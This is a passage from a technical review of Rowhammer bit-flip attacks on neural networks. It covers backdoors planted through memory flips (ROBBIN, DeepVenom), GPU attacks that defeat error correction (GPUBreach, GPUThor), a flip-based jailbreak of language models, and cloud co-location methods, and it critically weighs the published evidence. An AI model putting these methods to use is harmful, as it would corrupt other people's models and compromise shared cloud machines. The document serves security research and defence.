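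In a physical test, Yao and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network with 93.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, running on a DDR3 desktop, by flipping three different sets of 13, 18 and 20 bits. The hammering took 66, 82 and 96 seconds, and each attack reduced accuracy to just under 11%, where random guessing would score 10%. Surveying the memory beforehand took much longer, about five hours for each of the 16 banks in the memory module.

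Yao and colleagues described their memory module, which had about 600,000 weak cells, as highly vulnerable. To see how the attack would work on sturdier memory, they limited the search to a random 0.1% of those cells. The search still found a way to ruin two of four networks, but it failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 was the smallest of the four and had so few pages that the search had little to choose from, so small models are not always the easiest to attack.

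### Building a backdoor out of unwanted flips

Stray flips are a much greater danger to a full-precision model. An attacker who hammers a page to flip one useful bit may also flip several harmful ones. ROBBIN, a 2026 attack by Roy and colleagues, is designed around this problem. It treats all the flips that a page of memory will produce as a unit and searches for an arrangement of the model's pages in which the combined flips create a backdoor.

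The attacker first surveys the chip, hammering each page long enough for the same cells to flip every time. The attacker then uses a formula to estimate how much each possible flip would help the trigger, and adds up the scores for each pairing of a model page with a memory page. Starting with the most promising model page, the attacker tries the 20 highest-scoring memory pages in a software copy of the model, including all the flips on each page. The attacker chooses the pairing that raises the attack success rate most while keeping clean accuracy above a set minimum, then moves to the next model page, stopping when the success rate reaches its target. The attack reached a 90% success rate using 33 to 46 of the 265 pages that a full-precision ResNet-20 fills.

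Roy and colleagues tested ROBBIN on a desktop computer with three DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Of the pages surveyed, 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% had weak cells, respectively. Still, the attack success rate was close to 90% on every module, for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and in both full-precision and 8-bit form. Clean accuracy stayed above 83%. Roy and colleagues say they got all these results by carrying out the whole attack on the hardware.

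An accuracy of 83% is well below where these models started. The ResNet-20 models fell from 90% to 91% down to around 85%, and the full-precision VGG-16 fell from 93% to a little above 85%. An owner who regularly tested the running model on labelled images would have a fair chance of noticing a loss of five to eight points.

The trigger is also fairly effective without the bit flips. It is a square patch that covers about a tenth of the image. With the patch added, an unaltered ResNet-20 assigned 62% of images to the attacker's class in its 8-bit version and 49% in its full-precision version. The full attack on the Micron module raised these rates to 95% and 90%. The flips therefore added a substantial 33 and 41 points, but someone with no access to the memory could have fooled the model about half the time with the patch alone.

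The most useful evidence in ROBBIN may be its tests of other people's attacks. Roy and colleagues ran *Don't Knock*'s method on the same three modules and measured attack success rates of 83% to 87% on ResNet-20, with an average clean accuracy of 80.4%. Tol and colleagues had reported 92.67% and 89.04%, respectively. On VGG-16, the method reached only about 63%.

OneFlip lost more of its effectiveness on real memory. In Li and colleagues' simulations, it succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images with almost no loss of accuracy. It still did well against ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak pages. On the Micron module, its success rate fell to 83.2% and clean accuracy to 77.7%, and on the Samsung module the figures were 66.7% and 64.2%. VGG-16 did worst on the Micron module, where clean accuracy dropped from 93.3% to 52.5%, a loss any owner would notice.

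These tests may somewhat understate how well OneFlip works. Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, although OneFlip depends on fitting its trigger to one neuron. An attacker who needs only a single flip could also look for a page with few other weak cells, or hammer less and accept a lower chance of success on each attempt. The direction of the result is still believable, since the unintended flips were enough to spoil the attack on two of the three modules.

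Roy and colleagues also report attack success rates of 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on ImageNet for an 8-bit ResNet-50. The ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of 88.8% before the attack, far above the 76.13% that Tol and colleagues give for a ResNet-50 on the same dataset, so the two teams probably measured accuracy differently. Roy and colleagues state that results came from hammering only for their earlier experiments, so it is unclear whether these two did as well.

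### Models on an integrated GPU

Many laptops and small computers have an integrated GPU, a graphics processor on the same chip as the main processor. An integrated GPU can read a model's weights directly from the computer's main memory, while a separate graphics card usually copies them into its own memory. If a program on the main processor corrupts the weights in main memory, the integrated GPU will compute with the corrupted values.

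In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) carried out backdoor attacks by flipping bits in the memory of an Intel desktop with 8 GB of DDR4. They attacked 8-bit and full-precision versions of ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on CIFAR-10. Across the six models, the attack success rate averaged 88.9%. Average clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.3%, and the full-precision ResNet-50 lost 11 points. The attacks used between 70 and 1,701 bit flips. Wang and colleagues report that they placed every targeted page where they intended and that every expected flip occurred.

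BridgeHammer does not confirm ROBBIN independently. It uses ROBBIN's method to design the backdoor, the two papers share three authors, and both experiments used the same model of processor. The two papers' results for the 8-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 are identical to the decimal. BridgeHammer adds a demonstration that the corrupted weights reach the GPU.

BridgeHammer also gives the attacker two powers that a cloud tenant would probably lack. The first is the power to pause the victim's program, which the attack does twice while the model is loading, once to rearrange the program's pages and once to hammer them. Wang and colleagues showed that the attacker can react in time, with a delay of 8 to 26 microseconds and at least 64 microseconds to spare, but they assume that the attacker has permission to pause the program. Linux normally lets an ordinary program pause only programs that belong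 to the same user account. Programs in one container usually cannot see those in another, and a program in one virtual machine has no ordinary means of stopping a program in another. The experiment therefore fits a malicious program already running under the victim's account better than it fits a stranger renting space on the same server.

Second, the attacker must be able to read the victim's model file. Downloading the same public model is not enough, because BridgeHammer works on the single copy that the operating system keeps in memory and shares among all programs that open the file. As with DeepHammer, this condition does not hold for two customers in separate virtual machines. It is more plausible inside a single organisation, where several containers on one machine may read from a common store of models.

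Much of this research assumes file access. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that DeepHammer, *Don't Knock* and Groan all rely on it. This is reassuring for cloud providers, since keeping customers out of each other's files is among the most basic things they do.

### Attacks during fine-tuning

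The attacks described so far last only until the platform reloads the model. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, avoids this limit by attacking while the victim is fine-tuning a public model (training it further for a new task). When training ends, the victim saves the weights with the backdoor in them.

An attacker who targets a model during fine-tuning cannot see its current weights, which change with every training step. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which public model the victim started from and has about 5% of the victim's training data. The attacker uses these to fine-tune five substitute models and looks for bit flips and a trigger that work on all five, in the hope that they will also work on the victim's model. Further training tends to erase the backdoor, so the attacker flips a first group of bits and later makes smaller corrections, often of one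 or two bits.

Cai and colleagues implemented the attack on desktops with DDR3 and DDR4 memory and report that more than 99% of the intended flips occurred. They tested five combinations of model and dataset, with ten fine-tuning runs for each. Between 11 and 49 flips gave an average attack success rate of 97.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about 0.1 points. Both results are far better than ROBBIN's. The backdoor also remains after a restart.

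In the control tests, which used the victim's model without any flips, the trigger succeeded on 1.5% of images for a vision transformer and on 58.6% for a ResNet-50 that classified satellite photographs. The flips therefore accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on the vision transformer but well under half of it on the ResNet-50.

The attack also depends on guessing how the victim trains the model. Cai and colleagues repeated it with other training algorithms and learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. Some combinations barely reduced the attack's success rate. The attack did worst on a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers, where its success rate fell from 95.8% to 58.0%. Under the original settings, the trigger alone had succeeded 53.5% of the time on that model without any bit flips, so the flips may have contributed almost nothing.

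Cai and colleagues ran the fine-tuning on ordinary processors, where the weights stay in main memory. Many companies fine-tune on GPUs with their own memory, which this attack does not reach.

### Getting by with less knowledge

DeepVenom does not need the current weights, but it does need the public model they came from. Groan, the attack in *Tossing in the Dark* by Wang and colleagues (a different team from BridgeHammer's), relaxes this requirement in another way. The paper divides a model into an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a decoder, which turns those features into an answer. The encoder is public, and the attacker shares it with the victim through memory. The decoder is private, so the attacker can neither read it nor flip bits in it.

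This fits the common practice of adapting a public network, but it means the attacker cannot reach the layer that TBT and OneFlip alter. Groan has to change the encoder so that the trigger produces features that an unknown decoder will assign to the chosen class. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor was highly effective and largely preserved the model's normal performance. The assumption of a shared file is also more plausible here, because several users of one machine might use the same public encoder.

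CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, doesn't require knowing the model's weights, but it is designed to ruin a quantised model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. It exploits the values that quantisation usually leaves in high precision. An 8-bit image classifier usually stores its biases, the constants added to each neuron's total, as 32-bit numbers, and quantised language models keep some of their scaling values in high precision too. These values take up a tiny share of the memory, but flipping a bit in one of them can do great harm. In a ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision value lowered accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in an ordinary weight caused no loss.

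Almost any flip in these values does damage, so the attacker need not know what they contain or choose a particular bit. Abumandour and colleagues consider an attacker who has surveyed 1 GB of a very sturdy chip, on which only one bit in 100 million can flip. The attacker has about a 0.26% chance of finding a match for one exact bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of finding a match for at least one bit in the high-precision values, for each of the six image and speech classifiers they examined.

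They also carried out the attack on a desktop with DDR4 memory. After hammering 16 selected pages of memory, they measured the accuracy of four language models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The models had scored between 56% and 63% before the attack, and the median attack reduced each to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. Very small networks were harder to hit because their vulnerable values occupy only a small part of a page. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on the classifiers crashed the victim's program, and none of those on the language models did.

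CoarseHammer requires the attacker to know the network's structure, run under the same operating system as the victim, and track the victim's memory use as the model loads. The attacker does not need the model file, and these requirements are easier to meet than having to know the exact weights.

A flip that disrupts every input can land almost anywhere in the vulnerable values. Choosing the flips for a backdoor takes some idea of the weights, and Tol and colleagues say their attack cannot work without it. CoarseHammer is therefore not a step towards a backdoor that needs no knowledge of the weights. For a provider, the practical danger it adds is an outage or a run of useless answers, which customers would soon report.

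### A narrow range of models and machines

Nearly all the models in these experiments are small image classifiers. ResNet-20, the most common target, has about 270,000 weights, and the largest network that Cai and colleagues backdoored has 138 million. Only CoarseHammer attacked language models, and it reduced their accuracy to the level of random guessing. The hardware experiments therefore do not show that an attacker can plant a working backdoor in the kind of language model that many MLaaS customers now use. A larger model gives the attacker more memory pages to choose from, but *Don't Knock* also used more bit flips on larger models, from ten for ResNet-20 to well over a thousand for the ImageNet networks.

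All the experiments ran on Intel desktops with DDR3 or DDR4 memory, and every one that used DDR4 had a Coffee Lake processor, from a family Intel introduced in 2017. Servers use other processors and more memory modules, normally with error correction, and newer servers use DDR5. An attacker would have to work out again how such a machine arranges its memory and find a way past its protections.

The memory may also have been more prone to bit flips than average. Abumandour and colleagues cite a survey of 40 DDR4 modules in which the median was 33 flippable bits per million and the range was 0.11 to 2,065. The DDR3 buffer in *Don't Knock* had about 356 per million, more than ten times that median, although the two surveys counted differently. Researchers demonstrating an attack have a reason to pick memory on which it works. The reported rates of 99% or 100% for producing the intended flips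 apply to modules that the attacker had already surveyed and found suitable, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed on a randomly chosen machine.

In each of these experiments, the attacker's program and the victim's model shared one copy of Linux on a computer that the researchers controlled. The researchers could survey the memory for hours or days, and no provider moved the model to another machine in the meantime. For most of the backdoor attacks, they also knew every weight. A hostile program on a shared workstation might have similar conditions. A customer in a separate virtual machine would first have to flip bits in the victim's virtual machine, and the researchers did not try that with a neural network in any of these experiments.

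## Experiments on GPU memory and other accelerators

In the desktop experiments, the attacked weights were always in the computer's main memory. Many companies run their models on a discrete GPU, a separate graphics card that computes from a copy of the weights in its own memory. To change a model already running on such a card, an attacker has to change the copy in the card's memory.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach and GPUThor followed in 2026. Between them, these attacks ruined models' accuracy, causing wrong answers for everyone, and gained read and write access to the card's memory, which lets one program inspect and alter another's data. Both results are easy to confuse with a backdoor.

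### Why a graphics card is a different target

Discrete GPUs use different memory chips from ordinary computers. Gaming and workstation cards, and some server cards, have GDDR memory, while the most powerful data-centre cards have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks chips in layers. Rowhammer can affect both in principle, but a method developed for desktop memory may not work on either.

One obstacle is that the attacker cannot see where data is stored in GPU memory. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can look up the physical address of any piece of data, and researchers have worked out how those addresses correspond to rows of memory. NVIDIA's GPUs hide physical addresses even from the administrator. Lin and colleagues got around this by timing pairs of reads, which take longer when they need different rows in the same bank (a block of rows that can have only one row open at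 a time). They also found that the layout stays the same between runs when a program claims most of the card's memory, so an attacker can reuse the same map of rows.

Speed is another obstacle. A read from GPU memory takes about four times as long as a read from main memory, and the card Lin and colleagues tested refreshed its cells every 23 milliseconds, compared with 64 for DDR3 and DDR4, so a single task can make fewer reads between refreshes. However, GPUs run thousands of small tasks at once, and the team spread the reads over many of them to open rows about five times as fast as a single task could. The weakest cell they found flipped after a program had opened a nearby row about 12,300 times within one refresh period.

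The attacker's data and the victim's must also be in the same memory bank at the same time, which time-slicing allows. The scheduler that Lin and colleagues cite gives each program the GPU for 250 milliseconds by default, which covers about ten refresh periods. An attacker can therefore hammer during one turn and damage weights that the victim will use in the next. Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature, gives each customer separate memory channels, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives each customer whole GPUs. Lin and colleagues say both block their attack.

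### Eight bit flips on one card

GPUHammer tested three GPUs with error-correcting memory (ECC) turned off: an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, an RTX 3080 laptop GPU with GDDR6, and a rented A100 data-centre card with HBM2e. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each GPU for 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four banks, and the other two GPUs produced none.

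Eight flips across four A6000 banks is very few. The banks together hold 512 MB, about 1% of the card's memory, so each is 128 MB, the same size as the DDR3 buffer that Tol and colleagues surveyed for *Don't Knock*. That buffer had 381,962 flips, while the A6000 banks averaged two each.

Two of the eight flips could still each ruin a model. Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five ImageNet classifiers whose weights were stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. They moved the model to a random new position in memory before each attempt, so that the flip landed in a different weight, and reported the worst result of 50 attempts. Two of the flips hit the bit that changes a weight's size the most, and either one cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%. The other two hit bits that hold fine detail and had almost no effect.

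With one of the damaging flips, the attack did not need all 50 attempts, since eight were enough to remove over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. However, none of the eight flips fell on the equivalent bit of a 32-bit weight, and the attack did little damage to models in that format. Lin and colleagues expected to find suitable flips if they searched more of the memory.

This experiment confirmed on a GPU that a single well-placed bit flip can wreck a network, as Hong and colleagues had shown in simulation in 2019. The result is of little help in planting a backdoor, because that requires changing a particular weight, or one of a short list, and Lin and colleagues damaged weights at random.

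The attack also relied on the memory allocator, the software that decides which part of the card's memory each program gets. Lin and colleagues assumed that the GPU used RAPIDS, an allocator that immediately reuses any memory a program frees. The attacker could therefore free a piece of memory containing a weak cell and expect the victim's model to be stored there. NVIDIA's standard allocator takes longer to reuse memory, and Lin and colleagues left that case for later work.

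### From a flipped bit to control of the card

Because so few flips were available, the next three attacks targeted the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. Every program on a GPU refers to its data by virtual addresses, which the page tables translate into physical locations. The driver keeps these tables in the card's memory, where Rowhammer can reach them. If a single flip makes an entry in the attacker's table point to another part of the same table, the attacker can rewrite the table and reach any location on the card, including other customers' models.

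GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, and GeForge, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, both did this on an A6000. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) summarise the two attacks in *GPUThor*. GDDRHammer hammered the rows on both sides of its target and produced an average of 94.8 bit flips per bank, while GeForge produced 2.2. Both gained control of the host computer as well as the card, provided that the computer's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Turning on ECC would have stopped both attacks. The summary does not mention any damage to a neural network from either attack.

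In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) also attacked an A6000 with ECC off. They found 34 bit flips in six banks, nine of them in positions that could redirect a page-table entry. Finding a usable flip took about three hours on average, and after that the attack gained read and write access to all of the card's memory in under 20 seconds. The attack can run while other programs take turns on the same GPU.

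In one test, an attacker used this access to recover another program's secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though each key stayed in the card's memory for less than a millisecond. In another, the attacker copied the weights of language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which took about a minute and a half per model. Simple statistics on the weights were enough to tell which of four public model families each model belonged to. The attacker could also exploit errors in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host computer while the IOMMU was on.

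In the test on image classifiers, Lin and colleagues altered cuBLAS, the NVIDIA matrix calculation library that all five models used, rather than the models' weights. They searched its 5,436 branch instructions (points where a program chooses between two paths) for one that would do the most harm. Disabling that instruction reduced every model's accuracy, originally between 57% and 80%, to about 0.1%, and changed the running time by less than 7%.

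Lin and colleagues describe this attack as stealthy. Checking the model's weights would reveal nothing wrong, and customers cannot inspect the library code in the GPU's memory. But an accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes is no better than random guessing, so anyone who looked at the answers would soon know that something was broken. The attack ruined the model, as GPUHammer did, although this attacker had the means to do something subtler.

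The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that the full attack had worked on only one GPU. They also thought the attacks on models and keys added little, since an attacker who can read and write any memory can obviously carry out both.

### Thousands of flips, with and without error correction

An attacker avoids the memory's built-in protection against Rowhammer by mixing reads of the rows next to the target with reads of decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks read both kinds of row about equally often and so spent much of their time on decoys. GPUThor concentrates its reads on the rows next to its target. This is harder on a GPU than on an ordinary processor because the GPU tends to merge repeated reads of the same row into one, so Lin and colleagues first had to find a way to keep the reads separate.

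The experiment compared GPUThor with GPUHammer's method on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank with ECC off. The last column counts 16-byte groups of data in which GPUThor flipped two bits.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer's method | Flips, GPUThor | Increase | Groups with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 790 times | 13 |
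| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 987 times | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 143 times | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 2,602 times | 53 |

The largest increase in bit flips over earlier attacks on a single card is 2,602 times. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times compares the A5000 under the new method with the A6000 under the old one, and the A5000 was much more vulnerable to begin with. The claimed 500-fold improvement on GDDRHammer also compares different cards, and falls to about 150-fold if both figures come from an A6000. Even so, these cards went from a handful of flips to tens of thousands.

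Lin and colleagues rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. They ran their tests inside virtual machines that they controlled, and no other customer's data was at risk. Their results still show that hardware in commercial use can be vulnerable, which tests on a laboratory desktop could not show. With ECC off, they also repeated GPUBreach's attack on all four cards. The attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, including the search for a usable flip, whereas GPUHammer's method took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

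ECC had stopped every earlier GPU attack. On these cards, it appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in the group flips, ECC corrects it. If two flip, ECC detects the error but cannot repair it, and the driver stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If three flip, ECC can treat them as a single error, change the wrong bit and let the program keep running on corrupted data.

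Lin and colleagues could test this only on the A6000, the one card they owned. With ECC on, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it did not detect. They estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud GPU out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, based on about one crash an hour and an average repair time of 0.3 hours from another study. The card also retires a damaged row after each crash and eventually runs out of spare rows. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 reported itself as defective, which would make it eligible for replacement.

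Lin and colleagues used the same errors to take over the host computer with ECC on. The triple flip was more useful because the card did not detect it, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked, but only with the IOMMU off. The card detects a double flip but keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted page table. Preparation took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

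The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated it only on the A6000. They also assumed that nobody else was using the card, which makes its memory layout predictable. Their experiment therefore shows that a user can take control of the machine running their code. It does not show one tenant attacking another's data while ECC is on, and they did not test the attack on a neural network.

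TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives a rate of one reset every two hours, half the rate in the paper.

### No demonstrated backdoor, but a plausible route

None of the three Toronto papers, GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor, reports planting a backdoor in a model on a discrete GPU or cites anyone who has done so. The earlier backdoor attacks they discuss either targeted main memory or were simulated, as in ProFlip. GPUThor surveys work up to August 2026, so it would probably mention a well-known demonstration from before then, but it could have missed a less prominent one.

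The closest result to a backdoor that the GPUBreach paper mentions is *PrisonBreak*, by Coalson and colleagues. According to the GPUBreach paper, that attack used bit flips in GPU memory to jailbreak language models, making them answer requests they had been trained to refuse. The title of *PrisonBreak* gives a maximum of 25 flips. Jailbreaking a model is a more selective change than ruining its accuracy, but a jailbroken model is backdoored in the sense used here only if it behaves normally until it sees a trigger.

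An attacker with GPUBreach's level of access could very probably plant a backdoor, though this is an inference from what the access allows, and none of these papers tested it. The attacker could copy the victim's weights from the card, so they would not need to know them in advance. They could then use the copy to develop a backdoor on another machine, by ordinary retraining on poisoned data if that worked best, and write the new weights over the old ones. Reducing the backdoor to ten bit flips, or one, would no longer matter, because write access can change any number of bits without disturbing their neighbours.

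The attacker would still have to share the GPU with the victim, locate the victim's weights in the card's memory, and get inputs containing the trigger to the model before the platform reloaded the model. Lin and colleagues attacked the library code instead of the weights because they consider altered weights easy to detect.

A direct attack on the weights also looks more feasible than it did in 2025. In GPUHammer, the attacker could shift a model through memory in steps of 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits. If weak cells are spread evenly, about one in 2,048 will line up with any particular bit of the model. Eight weak cells would very rarely include a match. The 57,247 that GPUThor found on the A6000 would include about 28, and OneFlip needs only one, although some of the 28 would flip in the wrong direction. This rough estimate assumes that ECC is off, the victim uses the same allocator, and the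 attacker can occupy the rows next to the chosen weight, which would be difficult if the model filled the surrounding memory.

### Workstation cards and data-centre cards

Every successful attack in these papers was on an NVIDIA workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The cards were all from the Ampere generation, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Cloud providers rent these cards out, but they run the largest models mainly on data-centre GPUs with HBM.

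Tests on HBM have so far produced no bit flips. GPUHammer produced none on the A100, and GPUThor, a far stronger attack, produced none on the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2. GPUThor also failed on the A10, L4 and L40 server cards, on newer workstation cards with GDDR6, and on the RTX 4090 gaming card, so GDDR memory is not always vulnerable. For each of these cards, Lin and colleagues hammered addresses drawn from 1 GB of memory.

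These failures are weak evidence that HBM is safe. The A100's memory chips have built-in error correction, which could hide single bit flips. The attacks were also developed for GDDR6, and other memory may need a different approach. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which HBM2 chips suffered bit flips after a nearby row was opened about 20,000 times. The researchers in that study controlled the chips directly with test equipment, so they did not have to get past a GPU's hidden addresses and slow reads. GPUBreach reports that NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU generations used in many AI data centres, among those that Rowhammer may affect.

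NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also respond to an uncorrectable error by stopping only the affected program, which would make it harder for one tenant to crash everyone else's work. Lin and colleagues point out that this would not help against a triple bit flip that ECC does not detect.

### Responses from NVIDIA and the cloud companies

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025, and later told AWS, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and in July published a security notice that recommended turning on ECC, which slows the GPU somewhat and uses some of its memory. The researchers thank the cloud companies for responding promptly but do not say what the companies did.

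The GPUBreach team reported its attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and then to the same three cloud companies. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. Google paid the team a $600 reward, a small sum for an attack that can take over a host computer. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, but withheld the providers' names to protect customers.

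GPUThor undermined NVIDIA's main recommendation. The team reported it on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new notice to 21 August and the planned release of the attack code to 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, passed the notice on to its members. OSG noted that GPUThor had no CVE, the identifier for tracking a known security flaw, and that Rowhammer is not specific to NVIDIA. TechRadar reported that there was no patch either.

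The GPUThor team also told the provider of its rented cards that ECC was off. None of the three papers describes any change a cloud company made in response to these reports.

### Shared reprogrammable chips

Some clouds also rent FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange for a particular task, such as running a neural network. Researchers have studied what could happen if several tenants each used part of the same FPGA. The tenants would share a power supply, which would give an attacker a way to interfere without accessing the victim's memory.

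In *Deep-Dup* (2021), Rakin, Luo and colleagues built a prototype in which an attacker and a victim share a chip, and tested an attack on it. The attacker's circuits suddenly draw a large amount of power while the victim's part of the chip is fetching weights from memory. This makes the victim receive one block of weights twice instead of receiving the next block. By timing the power draw, the attacker could lower a model's overall accuracy or make it misclassify images from one chosen class. The researchers demonstrated the attack on six image-classification and object-detection networks.

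The errors in Deep-Dup depend on the attacker's timing rather than on a trigger in the input, so the attack does not plant a backdoor. Because the stored weights stay correct, the attacker has to repeat the disturbance each time the chip fetches them.

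## Observations of real clouds: co-location and failures of separation

In the hardware experiments, researchers put the attacker's program and the victim's model on the same machine themselves. On a commercial cloud, the provider decides where each customer's program runs and doesn't tell customers who else is using the same machine. An attacker who wants to share a machine with a particular model can only choose how many machines to rent, when and where, and then look for signs that it worked.

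Attack papers tend to treat co-location as a solved problem. Abumandour and colleagues, for example, call it feasible with standard techniques and cite earlier work. Several teams have measured it on commercial clouds, usually by renting machines under two or more accounts, treating one account as the victim, and counting how often another account's machines are co-located with the victim's.

### Landing beside a virtual machine

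Ristenpart and co-workers did the first such study in 2009, on Amazon's EC2. In each of 30 trials, they started one victim machine and, within five minutes, rented 20 more from another account. In 12 trials, at least one of the 20 shared a physical computer with the victim. They also tried to reach 1,686 web servers that other customers were already running. Over 18 days, 1,785 rented machines shared physical computers with only 141 of those servers, or 8.4%, so knowing when a victim starts up helps an attacker a good deal.

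Each physical computer ran a management system with its own network address, and the team counted two rented machines as neighbours if their traffic passed through the same management system. Amazon later removed the simplest way to check for neighbours, and cloud providers moved customers into virtual private clouds, which give each customer a separate private network. These changes made the old methods of finding neighbours largely useless, but customers still shared computers. *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2015) demonstrated a new way to achieve co-location inside Amazon's private networks.

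Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues compared EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (2015). They rented 10 to 30 small virtual machines each for a victim account and an attacker account, and repeated this at least 190 times on each cloud. To find machines that shared a physical host, they put a heavy load on the memory system from one machine and checked whether another slowed down.

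They compared their success rates with a simple benchmark in which the provider places every machine at random. If v victim machines occupy v of the N computers in a data centre and the attacker rents a machines, the chance that at least one lands beside a victim is

1 − (1 − v/N)^a.

Varadarajan and colleagues set N to 1,000. With ten machines on each side, the chance is about 10%. The measured rates were much higher:

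| Cloud | Victim and attacker machines | Measured success | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 10 and 10 | 90–100% | 10% |
| EC2 and Google, smaller regions | 10 and 10 | 100% | 10% |
| EC2, main eastern US region | 20 and 20 | 88% | 33% |
| All three | 30 and 30 | 100% | 60% |

The results depended on when the two accounts started their machines. In EC2's eastern region, machines started at the same moment never shared a computer. Waiting five minutes between starts gave the 88% in the table, and waiting about four hours raised it to 100%. The benchmark also overstates the attacker's chance under random placement, because even the smallest Amazon data centres reportedly held about 50,000 servers. With that many servers, ten attacking machines placed at random would have only a 0.2% chance of sharing a computer with at least one of ten victims.

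The 100% rates come from few trials. Varadarajan and colleagues ran each combination at most nine times, and sometimes only three times in the smaller regions. Their summary also reports 100% for ten attacker machines against ten victim machines on Azure, but their detailed results include a run with no co-location, so the table above uses the range they give elsewhere. They used only one victim account on each cloud, and the rates might differ for other customers if a provider considers the account when placing machines.

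Success here means landing beside any one of at least ten victims, so an attacker who wants to alter a model on one particular machine faces longer odds. When 20 attacking machines started an hour after 20 victims in EC2's eastern region, they landed beside an average of 3.57 victims, giving each victim about an 18% chance of being co-located with an attacker. That is still high for an attempt costing about 50 cents. Across all three clouds, an attempt cost between 14 cents and about $8.

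An attacker must also recognise the victim without its help. To show how this could work, Varadarajan and colleagues sent ordinary requests to a test website while straining the memory of a computer that hosted part of it. The average response time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds. The difference shrank as they spread the site over more servers, and with nine it was too small to be useful. A model that runs on many machines would be similarly hard to find this way.

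### Landing beside a serverless function

On a serverless platform, customers upload code and the provider starts containers to run it when requests arrive. Customers cannot choose a machine, and containers start and stop with demand, which should make it harder for an attacker to share a machine with a chosen victim. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba all report that customers commonly use these platforms to serve machine-learning models (Yang et al., 2026).

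*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) tested Google Cloud Run with one attacking account and two victim accounts in three US data centres. Simply launching 4,800 containers from the attacking account often put none of them on a machine with the victim's containers. Cloud Run tends to place each account's containers on a particular set of machines, and the attacker's set often had no machines in common with the victim's.

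Zhao and colleagues then found that Cloud Run spreads a service over more machines when demand is heavy, and used this to place containers across much of the data centre. The table gives the share of the victim's containers that shared a machine with at least one of the attacker's. Cloud Run offers an older environment, which was the default when they tested it, and a newer one that puts each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

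| Data centre | Victim account | Simple launch | Planned launch | Planned launch, newer environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | A | 0% | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| us-east1 | B | 0% | 99.7% | 88.7% |
| us-central1 | A | 0% | 61.3% | 40.7% |
| us-central1 | B | 81.0% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| us-west1 | A | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| us-west1 | B | 0% | 100% | 97.3% |

These figures are more informative about a chosen victim than those from 2015 because they measure the share of the victim's containers that the attacker reached, rather than whether the attacker reached at least one. Varying the number of victim containers from 20 to 200 made little difference in most cases. In the largest data centre, us-central1, the attacker occupied 904 machines at once, out of at least 1,702 that the researchers could identify.

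The planned launch cost $23 to $27, not including what it takes to get an account that can launch so many containers. Zhao and colleagues note that providers often limit new accounts to as few as ten containers per service and raise the limit only after months of steady use. A criminal facing such a limit would have to prepare an account in advance or steal one.

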